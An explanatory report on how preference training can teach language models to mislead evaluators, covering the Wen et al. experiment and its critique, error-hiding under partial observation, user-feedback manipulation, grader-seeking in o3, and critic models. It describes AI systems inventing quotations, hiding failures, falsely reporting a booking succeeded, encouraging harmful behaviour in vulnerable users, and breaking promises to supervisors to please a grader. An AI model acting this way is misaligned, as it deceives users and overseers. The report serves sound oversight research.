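# Detecting and countering evaluator-misleading behaviour learned during preference training

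## Preference training and the gap between correct and convincing answers

Preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model to produce outputs people rate highly. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, and most well-known chatbots since have gone through some version of it. Developers use it when they cannot define a good answer in advance, but a person shown two answers can usually pick the better one.

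In preference training, the raters who score a model's outputs have limited time and knowledge, and they sometimes approve wrong answers. If training rewards approval, it also rewards the kinds of wrong answer that raters tend to approve. A model could then finish training no more accurate than it started, with mistakes that are harder to spot. How often this happens and what anyone can do about it depend on how the training works and on what counts as misleading a rater.

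### How the training works

Preference training starts from a model that already answers questions. A raw language model only continues text, so developers first train it on example questions with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. It used about 10,000 such examples, then 33,000 prompts for learning what raters prefer, then 31,000 prompts for the final stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

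Next, developers collect comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, and both answers may be wrong.

Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

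P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the comparisons.

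Last comes the optimisation. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

KL divergence measures the distance, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can drift toward nonsensical text that scores well.

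Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects training only through the raters' choices, and only as far as raters can recognise it.

In practice, developers usually repeat this loop many times, updating the comparisons and the reward model as they go, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Lambert also describes preference training as just one part of how developers now finish a model. Another part is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics, so developers rely less on raters. There is often no such check for a summary of a long report or an argument about what a passage means.

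### Three rewards that can come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested preference-trained models on human raters, distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it may take several experts with no time limit. The human reward is whether an individual rater approves the answer under time pressure. The training reward is the automatic score the optimiser uses, normally the output of the reward model.

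The human reward stands in for the true reward, and the training reward stands in for the human reward, so flaws in one carry over to the next. Hurried raters use shortcuts, which lead them to miss subtle errors and overrate assertive or long answers. A reward model fitted to their choices learns the same biases. Optimisation then favours whatever raises the score, and on a hard question it may be much easier to sound right than to be right. Raising the training reward without doing better at the intended task is called reward hacking. If the same behaviour also misleads real raters, the human reward rises while the true reward stays flat.

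In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and preference training changes how it writes but not its accuracy.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that raters accept (of 60) | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept (of 40) | 16 | 26 |
| Approval | 70 | 80 |
| Correctness | 60 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |

A developer who looks only at approval sees a ten-point improvement, all of which comes from wrong answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct, rises from 16 in 40 to 26 in 40.

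Approval can rise for harmless reasons, so a rise alone would not prove much. If training had only made the right answers clearer, so that raters accepted all 60 of them, approval would rise to 76, while correctness would stay at 60 and the false positive rate at 40%.

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, can rise even when no wrong answer has become more convincing. Suppose raters accept 16 of a model's 40 wrong answers, a rate of 40%. If training then fixes ten blatant mistakes that raters had always caught, raters still accept 16 of the remaining 30, and the rate rises to 53%. Wen and colleagues guard against this by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

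### What it is to mislead a rater

An output misleads a rater when it is wrong and the rater accepts it because of its presentation, meaning that the same rater would probably have rejected the same mistake in a plainer form. Since this definition is based on the output's effect rather than on what the model knows or wants, researchers need only an answer key and a group of raters to study misleading outputs.

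Misleading an evaluator is a narrower category than error. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty and the rater doesn't know the year, the rater may accept the answer, but not because of how it was presented. The rater would have accepted any nearby year. Since some false positives arise this way, a change in the false positive rate is better evidence of misleading behaviour than the rate's level. If the rate rises while the questions and the pool of raters stay the same, the most likely explanation is a change in the outputs.

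Hallucination, where a model makes up facts or quotations, overlaps with misleading evaluators but is not the same. Wen and colleagues found that their models invented evidence before and after preference training. The evidence invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters found the evidence invented afterwards more convincing. A model could therefore, in principle, mislead raters far more after training even if it hallucinated just as often.

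Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, by flattering them or agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of truth. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. Sycophancy depends on the user having an opinion to agree with or a vanity to flatter, whereas a persuasive argument for the wrong answer to a reading question can mislead a rater who has no opinion on the matter.

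Much reward hacking misleads no one. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly because this earned points. In another, a summariser trained on a word-overlap score produced barely readable text. The training reward rose in both cases, but anyone who looked could see that something had gone wrong. Wen and colleagues argue that such hacks are less harmful, because people can reject the bad output, and arise more easily, because the optimiser works directly on the training reward. The optimiser has no access to the judgements of the raters who later evaluate the model, so a hack misleads those raters only if it works on people as well as on the reward model.

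Lying requires believing that a statement is false and wanting the listener to accept it. Misleading, as the term is used here, requires neither, nor even a false sentence. A shopping assistant can mislead by listing only true facts about a product and leaving out the one that rules it out for the buyer, which is called paltering. In an experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above 80%, and in a simulated marketplace it made paltering and unverified claims more common. Defining misleading by its effect groups together models with very different internal states, from one that tracks the truth and steers the rater away from it to one that does not represent the truth at all. These differences, sometimes described as levels of deception, are important for detecting misleading behaviour from a model's internal states.

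Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour unintended sophistry when it comes out of ordinary preference training without anyone aiming for it. They contrast it with intended sophistry, or more plainly implanted deception, which researchers install on purpose through a prompt, training data or a reward built to be exploited. For example, researchers trained a model to write subtly insecure code whenever a trigger appears in its instructions. "Intended" refers to the researchers' aims and leaves open whether the model has any intentions.

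### Two hard cases

In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their raters judged programs largely by writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. They therefore set the training reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. If a program passes both tests but fails on larger inputs, and the rater accepts it, has the program misled the rater?

It seems right to count the results of a few obvious tests as part of a program's presentation, since they are a large part of what a rater can see in a few minutes. One could object that the program makes no claims and does handle the easy inputs, that a beginner's honest attempt could fail in the same way, and that the rater tested too little. It is harder to tell whether the "because" in the definition is met. A single program cannot settle this, so wrong programs from before and after training have to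 be compared. If they pass the rater's own tests more often after training without being any closer to correct, the training has shaped the errors to fit what the rater fails to test, and the definition applies. If the programs only got better at easy inputs and no worse elsewhere, "plain error that the rater missed" is the fairer description.

In the other case, a model argues confidently without having been given the evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a challenge to the same study. They found that the training code cut the stories in a reading task so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text. The reward model received no story at all. When the answer is missing, the model being trained can only guess, and it earns reward by arguing persuasively for its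 guess.

When the model guesses wrong and its argument persuades the rater, the presentation has given the rater a false belief. This is misleading by the definition given here, but it is not lying, because the model had no correct answer to conceal. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that a set-up like this is too unrealistic to count as ordinary preference training. They may well be right, but their objection concerns the cause of the behaviour, and a model from a botched training run can still mislead a rater. Whether to call the result *unintended sophistry* is a separate question that depends on how ordinary the training was.

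The case also shows that the definition misses correct guesses supported by invented quotations. A guesser choosing between two options is right about half the time, and the true reward in this task depends only on the chosen option, so these correct guesses count as successes on every measure above.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The raters discussed so far miss things they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who cannot see everything. An assistant that runs commands on a computer or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's view.

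In this model, a rater sees an observation, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever outcome seems better on average under that belief. Standard preference training ignores this step and assumes the rater saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it maximises apparent performance (how good things look to the rater) rather than true performance.

The two can differ in either direction. Overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater's estimate is too high, counting zero whenever it isn't. Underestimation error is the same for estimates that are too low. It follows that

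apparent performance − true performance = overestimation error − underestimation error

This rule holds in the invented example. Before training, 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.16 − 0.06, and after training, 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.26 − 0.06.

Suppose the policy (way of behaving) that looks best to the rater is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The best-looking policy then has higher apparent performance and lower true performance than the truly best one, so apparent minus true performance is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the rater must overestimate the best-looking policy more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better than the truly best one and the rater overestimates it more. They call the second overjustification, where the policy performs worse than the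 truly best one but the rater underestimates it less. They prove that the best-looking policy must show at least one of the two, provided that a given state of the world always produces the same observation.

Deceptive inflation and overjustification can both arise when an assistant installs graphics software. In the first example, the assistant can add a snippet to its command that discards error messages. A user who sees a clean log may assume that the assistant never tried the risky step, when it actually tried, failed and hid the failure. If the user isn't suspicious enough, training rewards hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the overjustification example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a distrustful user takes silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. Training then rewards a long log that the user would rather not have. Similarly, a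 doctoral student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It applies to policies that are optimal after unlimited comparisons, which no real model is, and it does not apply where the truly best behaviour also looks best. Strictly, it also does not cover a rater who can see the whole program but lacks the time to read it all, though the unread lines can be treated as unobserved by analogy. On the other hand, the model assumes that raters weigh their beliefs consistently, which Lang and colleagues consider optimistic.

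Developers can only partly correct for what raters cannot see. If they knew exactly what a rater believes on seeing each observation, they could build that into the training, but in practice nobody has a full account of a rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulated settings where the standard method failed, and it produced the best behaviour in three. But sometimes different goals would lead a rater to make exactly the same choices, as in the error-hiding example, and then developers cannot tell those goals apart however much feedback they collect.

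That leaves two broad approaches. The first is to help the rater catch wrong answers. A second model, called a critic, can list an answer's faults, or two models can debate opposing answers while a person judges. The second approach is to examine the model's internals. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, can score an answer for deception without relying on a rater to notice it. This can work only if the activations differ when the answer is misleading, and the model that argued about a story it had never read is a reason to doubt that they always do.

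## Evidence that preference training makes errors harder to spot, and the challenge to it

The most direct evidence that preference training makes a model's errors harder to spot comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues. They put two small language models through preference training and paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after. The models got little or no better at their tasks, but raters were considerably worse at telling right answers from wrong ones after the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later read the training code and found faults that may have produced much of this effect. The dispute is over how far the result applies to ordinary preference training.

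### How the experiment worked

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word pieces). The researchers kept two of the four answer options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

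The researchers used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small for a chatbot. The researchers first trained them on example solutions, 531 for reading and 2,148 for programming, and then optimised them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They used three training rewards. One version of the reading model learned from a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 examples of people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question. Another learned from a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people enter prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

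The reward based on two easy tests resembled the raters' behaviour fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, while the correlation between one rater and another was 0.63. True correctness, measured by the full set of tests, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. The raters could see the passage, but someone reading 250 words a minute would read only about a fifth of it in that time. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes each and the option to run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programs. They dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed blindly with the model,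 which if anything should have made the remaining group harder to fool.

Raters did not know which model an answer came from, and nobody judged the same question twice. They gave their confidence that the answer was correct, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset: 100 that both models got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They then reweighted the results. Each false positive rate therefore rests on roughly 100 questions, which is a small sample, but the changes were larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of that size.

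### What happened to the raters' judgement

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

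The error rate is the share of all the raters' verdicts that were wrong, counting both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. With the task-specific reward model, it ended above 50%, which is worse than chance. The answers' correctness barely changed in any of the three settings.

The rises in approval and in errors can be combined to work out which mistakes the raters began to make. Every extra wrong answer they accept adds to both figures. Every extra right answer they reject adds to errors but takes away from approval. If correctness stays the same, then

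extra wrong answers accepted = (rise in error rate + rise in approval) / 2

extra right answers rejected = (rise in error rate − rise in approval) / 2

For programming, raters' error rate rose by 14.4 points and their approval rate by 14.3. This means that, per 100 programs, they accepted about 14 more wrong ones and rejected almost the same number of right ones as before, so wrong programs account for almost all of the gain in approval. With the task-specific reward model, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about 5 more right ones. With the general reward model, they accepted about 8 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected slightly fewer right ones. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly.

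Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the raters knew the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues found no sign that raters tried less hard with the later answers, which could have explained the result. Reading raters used the full three minutes for both models. Programming raters spent 558 seconds on each program written after training, compared with 540 on each written before, and their tests were slightly more numerous and more varied. Most raters got worse individually, so the averages were not driven by a few gullible people. Tests of whether the average rater's error rate had changed gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading models and 0.049 for programming. The programming result involves only ten people and is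 just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning makes outputs more convincing whatever the reward. As a control, the researchers trained more versions of the model directly on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. Raters on the reading task often chose "not sure", because this reward did nothing to improve the model's explanations. The control is good evidence that the imperfect rewards caused the effect, but it doesn't show whether they were imperfect in the same way as the rewards used in ordinary preference training, which became the main point of dispute.

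### How the wrong answers got through

The reading models argued for wrong answers more skilfully after training. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model invented quotations with figures for how much open access would add to the British economy, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. In other cases the trained model picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. The starting model sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, the model's arguments consistently defended one option, and their fallacies were subtler.

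The programs changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. Raters often looked first for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as code that reads past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less of it. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more branching paths, which made them harder to follow. Raters who could not follow a program tested it instead.

In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model's version passed 58.1% of the official tests, and a rater spotted the missing condition just by reading the code. The trained model's version passed 32.6%. The rater couldn't follow it, wrote three tests and accepted it when it passed all three. The trained model's program was less correct but did better on the rater's own tests, which points to misleading rather than plain error. According to Wen and colleagues, wrong programs from the starting model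 typically failed the first test a rater wrote. They measured the helper functions and branching across many programs but illustrated the other tactics with selected examples, so it is unclear how common those were. They also tried to detect wrong outputs with a probe, which did little better than guessing.

### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique began as an attempt to extend the experiment by using feedback from AI systems. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model. At first the results matched the original description, with training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team had released already answered B to 88.5% of questions. A model that gives the same answer to almost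 every question makes little use of the story, so the critics looked for the cause.

The critics found that the code kept only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of an average passage. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code could have kept about eight times as much. The critics' estimate that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered comes from GPT-4o, which compared the full and shortened versions of each story. GPT-4o seems a reasonable judge, since it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly with the full stories.

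The other fault was that the reward models never received the story. They could not check quotations against it, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one.

As the critics write, Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention the cutting. The critics also write that it does not mention the missing story, but an appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. Readers could easily have taken this omission for shorthand, because the table also leaves the passage out of the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive a shortened one.

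The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. It limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens, which cut off 30 to 35% of the descriptions. A model might learn to write denser code to fit the program limit, which could explain some of the loss of readability. The limit is a weaker explanation for why programs pass the raters' own tests, since the reward for passing two easy tests already accounts for that. The critics would be somewhat surprised if the token limits explained most of the programming effect.

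### The repaired run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the reading experiment with three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts to make the model reason before choosing an answer and to show the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word.

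Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. This time the training reward and correctness rose together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

The critics also report a rise from 36% to 70% for what appears to be the same run, and they don't reconcile this with the starting figure of 49%. A model guessing between two options would score 50%, so the 36% probably includes responses that ended before naming an answer. The critics describe incomplete responses early in training, while the model was learning the new format. If that explains the lower figure, some of the 34-point gain came from learning to finish an answer, and the 23-point gain from 49% better measures what the model learned about reading.

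Since three things changed at once, the critics ran an ablation, a version of the experiment that undoes one change. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model.

| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking, as the critics define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Old | Cut, and hidden from the reward model | Slightly lower than before | Yes |
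| Ablation | New | Cut, and hidden from the reward model | Near chance | No |
| Full repair | New | Complete, and shown to both | About 72% | No |

The last two rows differ only in the story, so the story explains nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The first two rows differ only in the model and prompts, and the reward hacking had already disappeared by the second. Something about Llama 3.1 or the new prompts was enough to stop it, but the critics did not test those two changes separately. This contradicts their summary, which blames the hacking entirely on the missing and shortened stories. They reply that either answer would show the original result is fragile, because the effect would depend on one older model or on small details of the prompt, which is a fair criticism but a different one from their criticism of the stories.

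Whether the ablation shows reward hacking also depends on the definition. The critics count a run as reward hacking when the training reward goes up and accuracy goes down. The broader definition requires only that accuracy fail to improve as the reward rises. Accuracy stayed near chance in the ablation, so the run would meet the broader definition if the reward rose. In the original experiment, accuracy was also nearly flat, yet raters accepted many more wrong answers.

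The critics did not repeat the study with human raters, which is the only way to settle whether the repaired models mislead people. The models' remaining errors could have become more convincing, even though a model that is right 72% of the time is more useful than one that guesses. The critics also re-ran only one of the three settings. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problem, because it never saw the stories even during its own training, but they haven't checked, partly because of the cost. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days.

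### The original team's reply

The original team replied to the critique in writing. They defended the cut stories by saying that truncation is common in popular training software, and that the largest companies may be able to train on long texts but many others may still have this problem. They said they had left out the missing story on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check each answer against a long text, and cited earlier debate experiments in which the judge could not read the passage either.

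The argument that raters are busy has some merit, but it applies better to the reward model than to the trained model. A rater in a hurry can still look up one suspicious quotation, and the judges in one of the debate experiments had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such help, so it was easier to fool than the people it stood in for. Raters' lack of time also does not justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question. The team's only defence of this is that truncation is common, but a developer who discovered that a model could not see the answer to seven questions in eight would surely treat it as a bug.

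The team also argued that the deception was unintended. They had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. They argued that an exploitable reward does not by itself make the result intended, since otherwise the result of any training on human preferences would count as intended. They also thought that fooling a person was different enough from fooling a flawed reward model to count as unintended. They saw intentionality as a spectrum and thought it worth knowing how details such as truncation affect deception.

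Most of that seems right, but the team now describes the experiment as a model organism with deliberate flaws in its reward models. This conflicts with the paper by Wen and colleagues, which presented the behaviour as arising from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted it with studies that use rewards designed to be hacked. A commenter on the critique made the same complaint and noted that other papers often cite the experiment as a natural example of misalignment. The commenter also had an AI model search the code, and it again found the truncated inputs, along with possible bugs in the reinforcement learning step that the commenter had not checked.

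The reading results are therefore good evidence that a model rewarded for arguing without the facts gets better at convincing people. But they don't reliably show how often this happens in ordinary preference training, and the measured effect is probably too large. The criticism weakens the programming result less, because the model received most problems intact and the critics do not expect the faults to explain most of the result. However, that result depends on ten raters and on a reward with a gap that any developer could have predicted.

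### Feedback from users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products, but they distinguish the user feedback involved there from the verdicts of paid raters. Paid raters are hired to assess answers, while users click thumbs up or thumbs down on conversations about their own problems and may reward an answer for agreeing with them or giving good news.

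In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

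The model also learned to target vulnerable users. In conversations modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues made some simulated users gullible and dependent on the chatbot, and had them reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. This would barely change an average over all users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original.

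Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though in some settings it led to subtler manipulation.

The objection to the reading experiment applies here too, since the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. They concede that some of the feedback is unrealistic but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. The booking example is the most convincing because it only requires users who can't see a failure and would be annoyed to hear about it, even if they aren't gullible.

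Another case comes from a real product, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive evaluations and user tests. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

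In this case, ordinary training raised approval while making the model worse, although no researcher was trying to produce bad behaviour, and the developer's own checks missed the problem. The case is weaker evidence about hidden errors because the fault was mainly flattery and excessive agreement, which users soon noticed. The developer also made several changes at once, so nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

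### Later training and the grader

A model might do well with its grader, the automatic process that scores its outputs, either because good work happens to score well or because the model has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Scores can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because both kinds of model then behave the same. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

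They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model acting on it. The opposition between the two parties matters. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a well-meaning model might have assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing. The measure is

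grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and leadership does not − rate when leadership wants it and the grader does not

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using that tool. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. In a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

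The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later versions absorbed the documents better. As a further check, the researchers measured a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap on one style choice was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

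The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes the limits of this evidence. The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The upward trend was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

The experiment is independent of the dispute over the reading task because it shares none of that code and the training came from a real company's production run. It did not test preference training on human ratings, and Højmark and colleagues did not ask people whether the later model's mistakes were harder to spot. But it does suggest a second way for a model to mislead raters. The reading models learned a style of argument that scored well with one reward model and happened to work on people too.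 A model that adapts to whatever it predicts will be rewarded could mislead people without that coincidence, provided it treated a human rater as another grader.

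## Critique models that point out errors to raters

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and lists the answer's faults. Each item on the list, called a critique, is a plain-language statement that part of the answer is wrong, usually with a reason. The rater checks the critiques and decides how good the answer is. Because a person still makes the final judgement, developers can add a critic to preference training without changing any later step.

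In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, one rater accepted a badly wrong program because it passed the rater's own tests. If a critic had pointed out that the program goes wrong whenever a list contains repeated numbers, the rater could have confirmed this in a minute by running one such case. Without a critic, the rater had to think of that case unaided.

### Why a critique can be easier to judge than an answer

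A rater may have to search a whole answer to find a fault, but only has to look in one place to confirm a fault that someone else has found. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI work that later critic models build on, compares this with the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve (the class P) and problems that may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check (the class NP). People who train a model by showing it good answers can teach it only what they can do themselves, but by judging its answers they can also teach it tasks whose results they can check.

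A rater who cannot check an answer directly may still be able to check each objection to it, and can then judge the answer good if no objection holds up. If the objections are also too hard to check, developers could train another model to critique the critiques. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes this option.

This argument assumes that the critic finds a valid objection whenever there is one. One confirmed serious fault is enough to reject an answer, but a lack of objections is only weak evidence that the answer is sound unless the critic would probably have noticed a fault. A rater who takes a lack of objections as approval will accept the faulty answers that the critic misses.

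Saunders and colleagues also list cases where the argument fails. An objection to a climate change plan may depend on an economic forecast that is no easier to judge than the plan. A model may detect that something is wrong without being able to put it into words. A misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a sound critique of a bad one. If developers train critics, which are also language models, on people's approval, the training rewards them for being convincing, just as it does the models they criticise.

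### The first trained critics

Saunders and colleagues studied summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The same model wrote both the summaries and critiques of them. In one case, it wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, then wrote in its critique that the summary should mention that the setting was a video game. The researchers collected critiques written by people and trained the model to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

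They then asked people to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. People with this help found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They found at least one fault in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for people working alone. They also rated those summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6.

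People who see a long list of complaints might agree with too many of them. To test this, one group wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and recorded what the flaw was. A second group found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critic, so they missed more than half of the flaws even with help. The writers of the summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

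Preference training usually needs raters to choose the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues tried this task first, using the combined judgement of five people as the standard, but the result is less publicised. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, while critiques written by the model brought only a small improvement that could have been chance. The evidence that critique models help people find faults is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help people pick the better answer.

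The researchers also compared what a model can detect with what it can explain. They trained it to say whether an answer had any flaw, and separately to describe a flaw. They then used each ability to choose the better of two answers, with a person checking whether the critiques were valid. On summaries, choosing by the yes-or-no judgement worked better than choosing by the critiques, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. One interpretation is that the model detected faults it did not report, which would be a reason to examine its internal activations. But the yes-or-no judgement could also have relied on cues such as a particular writer's style, which help predict quality but don't identify any fault.

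Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those answers improved faster than the difficulty grew. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold, and they didn't know whether it would continue once reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the critiques, as happens in preference training.

### How CriticGPT works

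OpenAI's next critic did use reinforcement learning. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes parts of the answer and comments on each one.

In one example, the task was to open a file only if it was inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's full path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this by giving another folder a similar name, such as "/safedir2". This was a real security hole, and anyone who reads the comment can confirm it quickly. CriticGPT also overstated minor issues in other comments on the same program.

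The training data came mostly from tampering, in which contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and then described it as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers updated this critic twice during the project, so contractors tested later bugs against an early version of CriticGPT.

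The requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler, but it was a fairly weak filter, and the researchers did not strictly enforce it. A critic that catches a certain bug 80% of the time has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of missing it at least once in three attempts. Many of the inserted bugs could therefore have been bugs the existing critic usually caught.

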